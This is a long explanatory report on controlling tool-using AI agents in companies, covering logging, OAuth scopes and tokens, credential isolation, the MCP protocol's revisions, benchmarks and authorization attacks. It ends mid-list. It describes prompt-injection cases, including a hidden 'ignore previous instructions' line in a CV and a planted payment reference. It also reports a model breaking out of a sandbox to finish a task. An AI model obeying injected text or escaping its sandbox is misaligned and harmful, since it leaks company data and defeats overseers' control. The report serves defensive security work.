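# Logging, permissions, revocation and credential isolation for tool-using AI in companies

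## What does a company hand over when it lets an AI model use its tools?

On its own, a language model only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when software runs it in a loop and carries out the actions specified in its output. Once a company connects the agent to mail, databases, an accounting system or code, it can, for example, look up an unpaid invoice and send a reminder. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's tools into retrieval tools and execution tools. Retrieval tools collect information, for instance by searching or reading a file. Execution tools change something, such as by sending an email or running a command.

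A company that connects an AI model to its tools gives the model access to data and lets it act with somebody's authority. The model chooses which of the available actions to take as it works.

### How the loop works

Suppose a finance employee asks an assistant to find the overdue invoices in the accounting system and post a summary to the team's channel. The assistant's software sends the model her message along with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to read or change something in another system. Here it might contain the name of an invoice-search tool and the value "overdue". The software runs the search, then sends the model a new request containing the original message, the tool call and the invoices that came back. The model may ask for another search or write a tool call containing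 the summary and the name of the channel. The software posts the message and sends the model the result, and the model writes a short reply to the employee.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes this loop in five steps, and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes nearly the same five. In both, ordinary software carries out the model's requests. Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." Because every request passes through that software before it reaches a company's systems, the software can check, refuse and record it.

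For a few tools, such as web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers instead of leaving it to the company's software. The model may search several times before the company's application receives any response. The company can leave such a tool switched off and can see afterwards what ran, but it cannot intervene between searches.

A conventional program could also do the invoice job. A programmer would write the query, the layout of the summary and the name of the channel, a colleague could read all of it before it ran, and the program would do the same thing every Monday. With an agent, nobody has written down the sequence of steps. One of the main contrasts Kim and colleagues draw is that programmers largely fix the workflow of traditional software in advance, whereas an agent can settle its workflow at run time, according to the task and the input.

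By default, OpenAI lets the model determine when to use tools and how many to use, but a developer can restrict it to a subset of tools or force it to call a particular function. Each restriction makes the agent more like a fixed program, with less of the flexibility that made it worth having. Tool calling works the same way whether the stakes are trivial or not. OpenAI introduces it with example tools that get the weather, open a user's account details and issue refunds.

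### Credentials and permissions

The invoice summary needs connections to the accounting system and the messaging service. Each connection needs a credential, a secret that proves the right to access a system, such as the password the employee types to open the accounts. The accounting credential must give permission to read invoices, and the messaging credential permission to post.

The quickest way for an employee to let an AI assistant use her tools is to give it her passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), an internet standard for giving applications limited access, explains why this is a bad idea. The application has to store the password. It gets far broader access than the job requires, and she cannot limit how long that access lasts. She can cut off one application only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others that use it. An attacker who breaks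 into any of those applications gets the password and everything it protects.

*Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes giving agents personal and company credentials as a common pattern. The post draws on public comments and conversations with industry but gives no count, so it is evidence that people do this, but not of how many do. Its main concern is accountability, because if the agent logs in as the employee, nobody can later tell which of them did what.

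OAuth lets an employee give an AI assistant access to a system without sharing her password with it. She logs in at an authorization server, the service that issues access tokens for that system, and approves the request there. The assistant's software then receives an access token, a usually short-lived credential that it presents with each call. Hardt gives the example of a printing service that needs someone's photos. The service receives a token for the protected photos and never learns the username or password of the account that holds them.

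Access tokens expire, so the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens. With one, the assistant could prepare the invoice summary every Monday without asking the employee to log in again. The refresh token goes only to the authorization server, never to the accounting system.

A token's scopes are the named permissions that determine what it allows. Slack, the workplace messaging service, requires an AI application to have the scope "chat:write" to send a message and "channels:history" to read a public channel. An assistant that only posts summaries therefore doesn't need permission to read the team's conversations.

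Most large companies have an identity provider, a central login system that records employees, their groups and their roles. If it lists an employee under finance, the company can let her connect an assistant to the accounts and refuse the same request from somebody in marketing.

A company usually gives a model more access than its task needs. One accounting connector that Anthropic lists for Claude offers twenty tools. The invoice job needs only one or two, probably those for invoices and aged receivables (money that customers owe, sorted by how late it is). The others include tools for profit and loss, the cash position, supplier bills, contacts and bank transactions. Judging by their names, they only read data, which reduces the risk, but they still expose most of what a competitor would want to know.

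Scopes can be just as wide. Xero, an accounting software company, has long had a scope called "accounting.transactions", which grants read-write access to invoices, bank transactions and credit notes. Xero's *Granular Scopes* announces narrower replacements, such as "accounting.invoices". Applications created since 2 March 2026 use the narrower scopes, and older ones have until September 2027 to switch. The messaging scope "chat:write" grants permission to send messages but does not specify a channel, such as the finance channel.

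Some connections require no credential at all. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call tools offered by other systems. The MCP client, which is part of the application, sends calls to an MCP server, which offers the tools and carries out the calls. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet, of which 40.55% let anyone who could reach them use their tools. The risk is probably smaller than that figure suggests, because most of the open servers the researchers examined in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with no visible sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and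 addresses.

### Instructions hidden in the data

So far, the employee has made the request and the model has chosen the action. But the model also reads whatever the tools return, and that text can change what it does next. In prompt injection, text the model reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter has a model score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in her CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve her for interview. David C argues that security staff tend to mistake prompt injection for a problem they already know how to fix.

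In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything in its context, the body of text it works from. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Training does reduce the risk. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 had a success rate of roughly 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

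In the invoice task, a customer could plant instructions for the assistant in a payment reference. The customer writes the reference when paying part of a bill, the bank passes it on, and the accounting system stores it with the transaction. If the assistant pulls recent transactions to see who has paid, the reference enters the model's context. It might contain an order to post the full client list in a channel that outside contractors can see. This would work even if the connector were flawless. "An audited connector isn't the same as audited data," Anthropic warns, and gives the example of a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub that passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned file into the context.

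The customer in this story has no right to post in the company's channels, but the assistant does. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority leads it to use that authority for them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, was allowed to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

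The compiler had authority "stemming from two sources", the user and its own licence, but could not specify which one to use for each file. Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The compiler could then write the user's output only to files the user had permission to write to.

That remedy is hard to apply to a model. The compiler could at least distinguish the file name that came from the user. A model receives the employee's request and the customer's payment reference as one run of text, and it cannot reliably track whose authority is behind each sentence. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises companies to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. He suggests that if a company cannot accept the remaining risk, the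 job may not be suitable for a language model.

He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This simple rule would block the attack, but applied strictly it would also block the invoice summary, because an assistant that had read a customer's payment reference could no longer post to the finance channel.

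The MCP server between the assistant and the service can also be a confused deputy, even with no model involved. In 81 of the 119 OAuth deployments that Zhou and colleagues could test fully, the server both accepted calls from clients and held its own delegated access to an outside service. An attacker who gets past the server's checks on clients can try to use that access.

Anthropic sorts the risks into attacks from outside, misuse by the user and misbehaviour by the model. The finance employee might ask for figures she should not see, or the model might send the overdue customers a stern email without being asked. Anthropic has seen its own models break out of a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code) to finish a task.

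### Four measures, and the meaning of "governable"

Companies that want to use agents despite all this rely on four measures:

- A record of every tool call lets the company find out what happened.
- Permissions that it can narrow and withdraw settle what the assistant may do and whether anyone can stop it. Withdrawing access before it would have expired is revocation.
- Credential isolation, which means keeping credentials out of the model's context and out of the environment where its code runs, settles who holds the secret. Anthropic points out that a credential that never enters that environment cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, a model or an attacker.
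- A common tool protocol bears on whether the same control works for every model, or whether the company has to build its controls again when it changes supplier.

Together, the four are meant to make the system governable. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) want agents to be "known, trusted, and properly governed". A system is governable if the company can decide what it does, see what it is doing, stop it, and account for it afterwards. For the invoice assistant, this means that someone in the company chose to let it read invoices and post in one channel, its calls are visible, an administrator can end its access within hours, and an auditor can trace a given message months later to the employee who asked for it.

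Tracing the message to the assistant can be hard. Slack's sample application for developers sends messages as the user, so a colleague reading the channel may see only the user's name. An assistant can also post the wrong total even when the company has permitted every action it takes and can see all of them.

In their February 2026 paper, Booth and colleagues posed most of these matters as questions for public comment. They asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie those actions to a human's authorization. They also asked how a company can give an agent the least privilege its job requires when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions the job will take.

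## What does a common tool protocol standardise, and can one model replace another behind it?

The invoice assistant needs only two connections, but a large company needs far more. Suppose it uses four AI applications from different suppliers and wants each to reach 25 systems. If every pairing needs its own connector, there are 4 × 25 = 100 connectors to write and maintain. With a common protocol, each application needs one client and each system needs one server, for a total of 4 + 25 = 29 pieces of software. A fifth application would need 25 more connectors without the protocol, but only one more client with it. Developers call this the M times N problem, and MCP is meant to solve it by replacing M × N connectors with M + N clients and servers.

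The sum counts pieces of software, not hours of work, and it leaves out testing how well each application works with each server, which a company still has to do. But fewer connectors also make control easier. With a hundred connectors, a company has to check permissions and keep records in a hundred places, in whatever form each connector's author chose.

### One invoice query from start to finish

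In MCP, the host is the AI application the employee uses, and it contains the MCP client. The MCP server for the accounting system can run on her computer or elsewhere on the network.

Before the assistant can look anything up, the client has to find out what the server offers. It sends a request called "tools/list", and the server replies with a definition of each tool. The one for invoices might look like this:

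```
{
  "name": "search_invoices",
  "description": "Find sales invoices by payment status.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "status": { "type": "string", "enum": ["draft", "paid", "overdue"] },
      "entity": { "type": "string", "x-mcp-header": "Entity" }
    },
    "required": ["status"]
  }
}
```

The input schema defines the values the tool accepts. Here the status is required and has three possible values, while the entity (which of the company's subsidiaries to search) is optional. The host passes all this to the model together with the employee's question. The model writes a call to "search_invoices" with the status "overdue", and the client turns it into an MCP "tools/call" request. The server looks up the invoices and returns them with the label "complete". If it needs more information first, such as which subsidiary the employee means, it returns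 "input_required" with a question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The host then adds the invoices to the model's context and the loop continues.

The protocol therefore covers only communication between client and server. Each model supplier has its own format for tool calls between the host and the model. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 models against the same MCP servers and still needed a separate adapter for each supplier's interface. The maker of the host normally writes that adapter, so most companies never see it.

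### From Anthropic's project to a shared standard

David Soria Parra proposed the protocol to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November that year. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) dates support for remote servers and authorization to March 2025. In December 2025 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which looks after widely used open-source software such as Kubernetes.

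Anthropic's competitors have also adopted the Model Context Protocol, which makes it a shared standard rather than a proprietary connector. The protocol's *Extension Support Matrix* lists ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot as clients, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published statements of support from Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry with its July 2026 revision.

Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million a month a year earlier. Total downloads have passed 5 billion. Automated build systems can download the same package repeatedly, so these figures are a better measure of how fast MCP has spread than of how many people use it. In July, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 950 servers in Claude's own directory.

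### The revision of 28 July 2026

Under the previous version, a client that wanted to call a remote tool first completed a handshake with the server to settle which version and features they would use. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to attach to every later request. This made it harder to run a server on several machines, because either each client's requests had to go to the machine that held its session, or all the machines had to share a store of sessions.

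The July revision removed the handshake and the session. Each request now carries everything the server needs, so any machine can answer it. The example below is a request for a British subsidiary's overdue invoices, with a few routine headers omitted.

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS-TOKEN      ← proves the right to call this server
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28        ← which version of the rules applies
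Mcp-Method: tools/call                  ← the type of request
Mcp-Name: search_invoices               ← the tool
Mcp-Param-Entity: uk                    ← an argument the server chose to expose

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,                              ← matches the answer to this request
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_invoices",
    "arguments": {                      ← the values the model supplied
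      "status": "overdue",
      "entity": "uk"
    },
    "_meta": {                          ← what the handshake used to settle
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "finance-assistant",
        "version": "1.4"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The lines above the first brace are HTTP headers, which network equipment routinely reads, and the rest is the body of the web request. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* requires every request to include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, but only recommends that clients identify themselves. The identity in this example is the application's, and no field names the model.

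Some jobs still need a memory between calls. If the assistant builds a report over several steps, the server can create the report, return an identifier (a "handle"), and let the model pass that handle back each time. *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) warns server developers against treating possession of a handle as proof of permission, and advises them to check on every call that the report belongs to the person asking. The handle passes through the model's context, where an attacker could obtain it through an injected instruction.

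The revision also set rules for future changes to the protocol. New features can now start as extensions, which are optional additions with their own version numbers. The maintainers must wait at least twelve months after marking a core feature as deprecated before they can remove it. In *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) promise two releases a year, the next on 30 March 2027. Companies that build their controls on MCP can plan around this notice period and schedule, but they had no such protection in July, when the removal of sessions broke existing software.

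### Why readable headers matter to a company with several models

A company that wants one set of rules for all its models can place a gateway between its AI applications and its MCP servers. The gateway has to identify which tool each request is for. In the old format, the tool's name appeared only in the request body, so the gateway had to parse every message before it could apply the rules.

In *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, Körbächer (2026) suggests that a security team might want to allow at most ten database queries per customer per minute, and none in a certain region from test machines. In most cases he had seen, nobody wrote such rules because they were too hard to enforce. Now the tool's name is in a header, and a server can have the client copy selected arguments into headers too, as with the subsidiary above. A finance department could allow "search_invoices" and refuse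 "delete_invoice" at the gateway, and the rule would apply to Claude, ChatGPT and any model the company buys later.

The gateway still has to decrypt the traffic, because an encrypted web connection hides headers as well as bodies. But it doesn't have to interpret the body, which much ordinary network equipment cannot do. A gateway that reads only the headers can detect that the assistant is posting a message, but not that the message contains the client list.

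A malicious client could also send a false header, with "search_invoices" in the header and "delete_invoice" in the body. The new specification requires any server that processes the body to reject such a request, but older versions have no such check. Körbächer therefore tells companies to refuse older traffic at the gateway, or to send it through equipment that reads bodies. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, warned before the release about such mismatches and about sensitive data in headers, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026). If a developer puts a customer's account number in a header, every device that logs headers may keep a copy.

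### Can the company swap the model?

Tool connections still work when one model replaces another. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) tested 24 models on tasks built from the same 121 servers, without rewriting the servers for each model. A company that changes supplier can keep its servers and gateway rules, provided the new application includes an MCP client.

Benchmarks give a fairly good idea of whether a replacement model will do the same job with the same tools. An early one, MCP-Universe, used 11 real servers. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports success rates on it of 44.16% for GPT-5 and 33.33% for Grok-4, both models from 2025. MCPMark had 127 tasks on five servers and, like MCP-Universe, checked results with purpose-built scripts. Bandi and colleagues point out that the work of writing tasks and checks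 by hand kept these benchmarks small, though two larger ones followed.

| | MCP-Atlas | DynamicMCPBench |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 34 on the current leaderboard | 24 |
| Servers and tasks | 36 servers, 1,000 tasks | 121 servers, 750 tasks |
| Who wrote the tasks | Human experts | AI models, from runs that succeeded |
| What counts as success | The final answer covers at least 75% of the expected facts | The agent produces the required effects in three attempts out of three |
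| Lowest and highest score | 40.2% and 88.1% | 7% and 51% |

MCP-Atlas comes from Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations. Its tasks don't name the tools to use, and each offers the model several plausible but unnecessary ones. On the current leaderboard, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scores 88.1%, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 87.2%, Claude Opus 5 85.8%, the open-weight GLM 5.3 84.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 81.8%. The top ten models are within six points of each other, with margins of error of about two points each. Bandi and colleagues also found that a model's score moved by between 2.1 and 4.6 points depending on which AI model graded the answers. The order at the top therefore means little, and a company would lose little on this measure by replacing one of the best models with another. It would lose much more by moving to a small, cheap model such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which scores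 40.2%.

Two models with similar scores can make different mistakes. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 76.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 75.3%, a statistical tie. But Bandi and colleagues attribute 36.3% of Opus 4.6's failures to stopping too early, compared with only 3.6% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 more often gathered the evidence and then drew the wrong conclusion from it, which accounted for 19.8% of its failures. In the invoice job, one model might leave out half the customers, while the other might list them all with the wrong total. Staff who have learned to look for missing customers may not notice the wrong total.

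The DynamicMCPBench scores are much lower, partly because Kamiński and colleagues count a task as solved only if the agent succeeds three times in a row. That is closer to what a company needs from a job it runs every week. But the rule explains only a small part of the gap, since the strongest models scored just 7 to 8 points higher on single attempts. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, their scoring and the models they cover. On DynamicMCPBench, average accuracy fell from 39% on tasks with one or two dependent steps to 13% on those with five or more. 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model, and only 2% were solved by all of them.

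Some of those failures came from the benchmark itself. The researchers replayed recorded tool results to give every model identical conditions, so an agent that took an unrecorded route received an error. They also found 104 tasks whose own reference solutions did not fully reproduce the required effects. Excluding those tasks raised every model's score by about six points but did not change the ranking. The differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than the low totals. The researchers have released their software, which a company can run against its own servers to test a replacement model before switching.

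Keeping the same model doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because servers change. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the version histories of 515 servers and found that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version. They then had a language model make similar changes to 123 working servers and tested 12 models before and after. GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. New and altered tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones had almost no effect. In a separate twelve-week check of remote servers, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. These servers came from a public hosting site, and a company's own are probably better maintained. Even so, a changed tool description warrants the same retesting as a changed model.

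### Optional features and crowded contexts

Extensions work only if both the client and the server support them, and clients don't have to support any. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol's support matrix listed eleven clients. All of them could display MCP Apps, small interactive screens that a server supplies. Only one, Archestra.AI, was marked as supporting enterprise-managed authorization, which lets a company control connections through its identity provider. Volunteers maintain the matrix, and it can lag. Anthropic, for example, said that month that it had already shipped the feature for Claude. A buyer should therefore test the feature rather than rely on the matrix.

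A safeguard can disappear when a company switches client applications, even if the model, the server and the tool stay the same. Arcade, which sells an MCP gateway as a solution to this problem, describes a tool that drafts an email and shows it to the user in an MCP App before sending it. The preview works in Claude, where the developer tests it, but a user with a different client never sees it. Important checks should therefore sit in the server or the gateway.

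The deprecation of Sampling also makes servers a little less portable. This feature let a server use the client's model, for instance to summarise a document, but the maintainers now tell server developers to call a model supplier directly. Jones (2026), a vice-president of the foundation that hosts MCP, supports the decision in *MCP Is Growing Up* but concedes that it can reduce portability and make work across several suppliers harder.

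Tool definitions cost money as well, because the host normally sends them to the model with every request. Kearns cites GitHub's measurements of its own automated workflows, where a server with 40 tools added 10 to 15 kilobytes to each request, or 200 to 300 kilobytes over twenty requests. GitHub cut 8 to 12 kilobytes per request by removing unused tools, and the workflows behaved as before. Offering unnecessary tools can also lead to unnecessary calls. In one workflow that only needed to examine local files, the agent called a tool for searching GitHub's repositories 342 times in a single run, 58% of all its calls. The company in the invoice example would therefore save money by offering two accounting tools instead of twenty.

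### The case for doing without MCP

Many developers would rather give an agent a command line, a text interface for running software. Models have been trained on decades of manuals and tutorials for common commands, so the agent needs no catalogue of tools. It can type a command directly and look up unfamiliar options in the program's built-in help. Critics' estimates of MCP's extra cost range from 3 to 35 times.

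*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and seven agent programs on one software task, consisting of six operations on a GitHub repository. Two of the programs had no MCP support. They completed every run, at between a fifth and a twenty-eighth of what the other five cost when those also used only the command line. MCP did not cause that gap, because none of the runs compared used it. When MCP was compared with the command line inside the same program, the cost ratio ranged from 0.43 to 29, which is too wide to support any general figure. Failures were equally common with both, but failed runs accounted for 12.9% of the spending on MCP and 2.2% of the spending on the command line.

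Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, kept the available actions the same and changed only the format in which six models received them. In a simulated household, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP-style tools and 56.7 with commands. In a simulated shop, it did better with MCP-style tools, scoring 64.4 against 59.5 with commands. Most of the models were small, and the simulations were very different from office work, but the result gives reason to doubt that a common format makes models interchangeable, because a format suits some models and tasks better than others.

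The command line is also harder for a company to control, which these costs don't reflect. A gateway can check a request for "search_invoices" against a list, but a shell command can combine several programs and do almost anything the account allows. Alier Forment and colleagues also found that agents often ignored the interface they were supposed to use, so the researchers had to remove the GitHub credentials from the agent's shell during the MCP runs to keep the comparison clean. Similarly, a gateway for MCP traffic gives a company very little control if the agent can reach the same system through a shell.

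A more modest alternative is to connect directly to a system's API, the interface it offers to other software. Many APIs already have a machine-readable description in the OpenAPI format. Lorna Mitchell, one of the format's maintainers, says she is adding a way to attach more background to each operation, partly to help agents (Coelho, 2026, *MCP Predictable Release Cycles, EU Recommends OpenAPI, and more with Lorna Mitchell*). For one application and three systems, direct connections may well be simpler than running MCP servers, and a gateway for ordinary web traffic can govern them. A supplier's proprietary connectors may well be simpler too, if a company buys its assistant and its office software from that supplier and expects to stay. Both options become less attractive as the company adds applications, or when it wants to change supplier.

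MCP is probably most useful in business systems such as accounting, where a model is less likely to have learned the commands and the company wants to approve each action by name. It is much less useful to programmers working on their own code. A company can use both MCP and a shell, as long as it decides which systems the shell may reach.

### What the protocol leaves open

MCP standardises the form of a tool definition but not its content. One accounting server may call its tool "search_invoices" and another "list_receivables", and only one of them may count an invoice due today as overdue. A company that replaces its accounting system therefore has to rewrite its gateway rules, even if both systems use MCP. The protocol also doesn't ensure that tool descriptions are clear or true. Kamiński and colleagues cite a survey in which 97% of them had at least one flaw.

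Different software can also implement the same specification differently. Jones warns that without shared tests a standard can drift towards whatever its largest implementation does. Under the new rules, a proposed change to the standard cannot become final until the project's Model Context Protocol test suite includes a matching scenario. This requirement helps with the format of messages, but it does not make two models choose the same tool.

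*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists other gaps that the maintainers want to close. They want servers to publish descriptions of themselves that a company can read before connecting, and to have better ways to notify clients of events. They also want a standard way for a server to recognise an agent that works while its user is away, or that hands part of a job to another agent. MCP's authorization rules still assume that a person approves access in a browser, but nobody may be there to do so when the invoice assistant starts its Monday run.

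## How does a company decide who may connect an AI system to which tools?

Under MCP's ordinary rules, employees make this decision themselves, approving each connection in a browser. An optional extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, lets the company make the decision through its identity provider instead.

### The ordinary route, one employee at a time

Suppose the finance employee connects the assistant to the accounting system for the first time. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client first sends a request without a token. The MCP server rejects it with status code 401 and the address of a document that names its authorization server. The client looks up that server, identifies itself, and opens the login page in the employee's browser. She logs in, sees which application is requesting which permissions, and approves. The authorization server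 then sends her browser back to the client with a short-lived code, which the client exchanges for an access token and sometimes a refresh token.

Another program could intercept the code as it passes through the browser. To prevent misuse, the client first generates a secret and sends only a hash of it with the login request, then reveals the secret when it exchanges the code for a token. A program that has intercepted only the code cannot get a token. This technique is called PKCE, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) requires every client to use it.

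The employee may approve more than the job needs. When the MCP server refuses the first request, it can list the scopes the request needs. If it lists none, the client requests every scope the server advertises, because a general-purpose assistant cannot tell which ones matter for invoices. The advertised list should contain only the minimum for basic use, but the server's developer decides what goes on it. If the assistant later needs another permission, such as one to issue credit notes, the client sends the employee back to the login page for a new token. It should then request the old scopes along with the new one so that the earlier tools keep working, which means permissions tend to accumulate.

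In a company with 500 employees and 8 MCP servers, this route requires 500 × 8 = 4,000 separate consents, or 8,000 if everyone uses two AI applications. Each new employee must first go through eight login pages per application.

The bigger problem is that the company cannot see all these consents in one place. Ordinary OAuth connects two applications directly, and the identity provider behind both logins never sees the connection (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, 2026). The company's login records show that the employee uses the assistant and the accounting system, but not that the assistant can now read the accounts. Each tool may give its own administrator a list of connected applications, but someone would have to check eight lists to find every connection.

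The company cannot enforce a consistent policy either. It may want only finance staff to connect an assistant to its financial accounts, but the ordinary flow gives it no way to set that rule. It also cannot require employees to use a work account. According to Model Context Protocol's announcement of the extension, an employee can connect a personal account to a work tool, and company data can then end up somewhere the company doesn't control.

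### From no rules to the July 2026 revision

The first MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024) had no authorization rules and left clients and servers to negotiate their own. This mattered less then because, according to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, people downloaded MCP servers and ran them on their own computers. Once servers moved onto the internet, anyone could try to call them. Dhamsania (2026) traces the changes since then in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* and warns that servers built in the first year probably rely on outdated assumptions.

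| Version | Main change to authorization | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None: developers choose their own method | |
| March 2025 | A common flow based on OAuth 2.1 | Every server has a different login scheme |
| June 2025 | Tokens for one named server, from a separate authorization server | A malicious server obtains a token that works elsewhere |
| November 2025 | Client metadata documents recommended | An application gives a false description of itself |
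| July 2026 | Issuer checks, credentials tied to their issuer, dynamic registration deprecated | A client sends a code or secret to the wrong authorization server |

Authorization is still optional in the current version, and the rules for it cover only servers that a client reaches over the web. A server running on the employee's own computer instead takes its credentials from that computer's environment.

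The March 2025 rules in Model Context Protocol (2025) allowed an MCP server to issue access tokens itself, and in the worked example it did. A developer who wanted to offer an invoice search could therefore end up building a login system as well. According to Parecki (2025), who contributed to the June revision, MCP servers no longer issue access tokens or handle logins under the revised rules.

The ideas behind these rules are older than MCP. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that OAuth deployments have dealt with the same concerns for years. These concerns matter more in MCP because one AI application may connect to many servers in different organisations, including servers its developer has never heard of.

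### Tokens that work in one place

Audience binding limits a token to one server, called its audience. Suppose the finance employee also connects her assistant to a currency converter whose owner is dishonest. The converter's MCP server names the accounting system's authorization server as its own. The employee recognises the login page and approves, and the client sends the resulting token to the converter. Without audience binding, the owner could use that token to read the company's invoices.

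Audience binding requires the client to name the server it wants to use, both when it opens the login page and when it redeems the code. The authorization server writes that name into the token. The converter would receive a token with its own name in it, and the accounting server would have to refuse that token. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced the client's part of this in June 2025 to stop malicious servers from obtaining usable tokens.

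The protection depends on the client, the authorization server and the MCP server. Clients must name the MCP server even when the authorization server doesn't support the feature, but then the token may contain nothing for the MCP server to check. WorkOS, which sells login software, wrote in September 2026 that many implementations still omitted both the parameter that names the server and the server's check.

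A related rule prohibits token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the client's token unchanged to another system's API. Many MCP servers stand in front of such an API, and passthrough is the easiest design. MCP servers must also reject tokens that were not issued for them. If the accounting API received the assistant's token from an MCP server, its log could attribute the request to the wrong source, and rate limits and monitoring that depend on knowing the caller could fail. Model Context Protocol's security guidance adds that someone with a stolen token could use a server that allows passthrough as a relay for extracting data.

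The MCP server therefore needs a separate token for the API behind it.

### Checking who issued the reply

A client that uses several authorization servers is open to a mix-up attack if an attacker controls one of them (Duende Software, 2026). In the invoice example, the employee starts connecting her assistant to a malicious MCP server, which names the attacker's authorization server. The attacker's login page redirects her browser to the accounting system's real login page. She approves, and the real authorization server returns a code to the client. But the client has the attacker's server on record for this login, so it sends the code there.

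Under the July 2026 rules, the client records the expected issuer (the authorization server's identifier) before it opens the browser. The authorization server should include its identifier in the reply. The client compares the two character by character, and if they differ, it must stop before sending the code anywhere. In the attack above, the reply would contain the accounting system's identifier, but the client would have recorded the attacker's.

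Authorization servers don't yet have to include the identifier. If a server neither sends it nor advertises that it does, the client continues without the check. The maintainers expect to require the identifier in a later revision.

The same revision protects the credentials a client uses to identify itself. The Model Context Protocol's list of changes requires clients to store these credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them and never to use them with another. Otherwise, someone who altered an MCP server's metadata could direct the client to a different authorization server and collect the client's secret.

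### How the authorization server recognises the application

An authorization server must identify the application requesting access so that it can show the application's name on the consent page and send the authorization code to the right address. The safest arrangement is for the organisations responsible for the application and the server to register the application in advance. But an AI application may have to connect to a server that didn't exist when developers released the application.

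The March 2025 rules used dynamic client registration, in which an application sends the authorization server a description of itself and receives an ID in return. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, a proposal by Carleton and Parecki (2025), lists the drawbacks. Authorization servers had to maintain ever-growing databases of registrations and trust whatever each application wrote about itself. An attacker could register under the name of a well-known assistant and have the authorization code sent to their own address.

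When an application uses a client metadata document, its ID is the document's web address. The document lists the application's name and permitted return addresses, and the developer publishes it. The authorization server fetches the document and checks the application's request against it. An attacker can copy the name but cannot publish a document on the real developer's domain. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) now ranks this method above dynamic registration but below advance registration. The server's operator can also restrict accepted documents to domains it trusts.

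Dynamic registration also made possible a confused deputy attack on MCP servers that use one fixed ID with another service:

1. The employee uses such a server to reach the accounting system and approves access once. The accounting system stores a cookie in her browser to remember this.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server, giving a return address under the attacker's control, and sends her a link.
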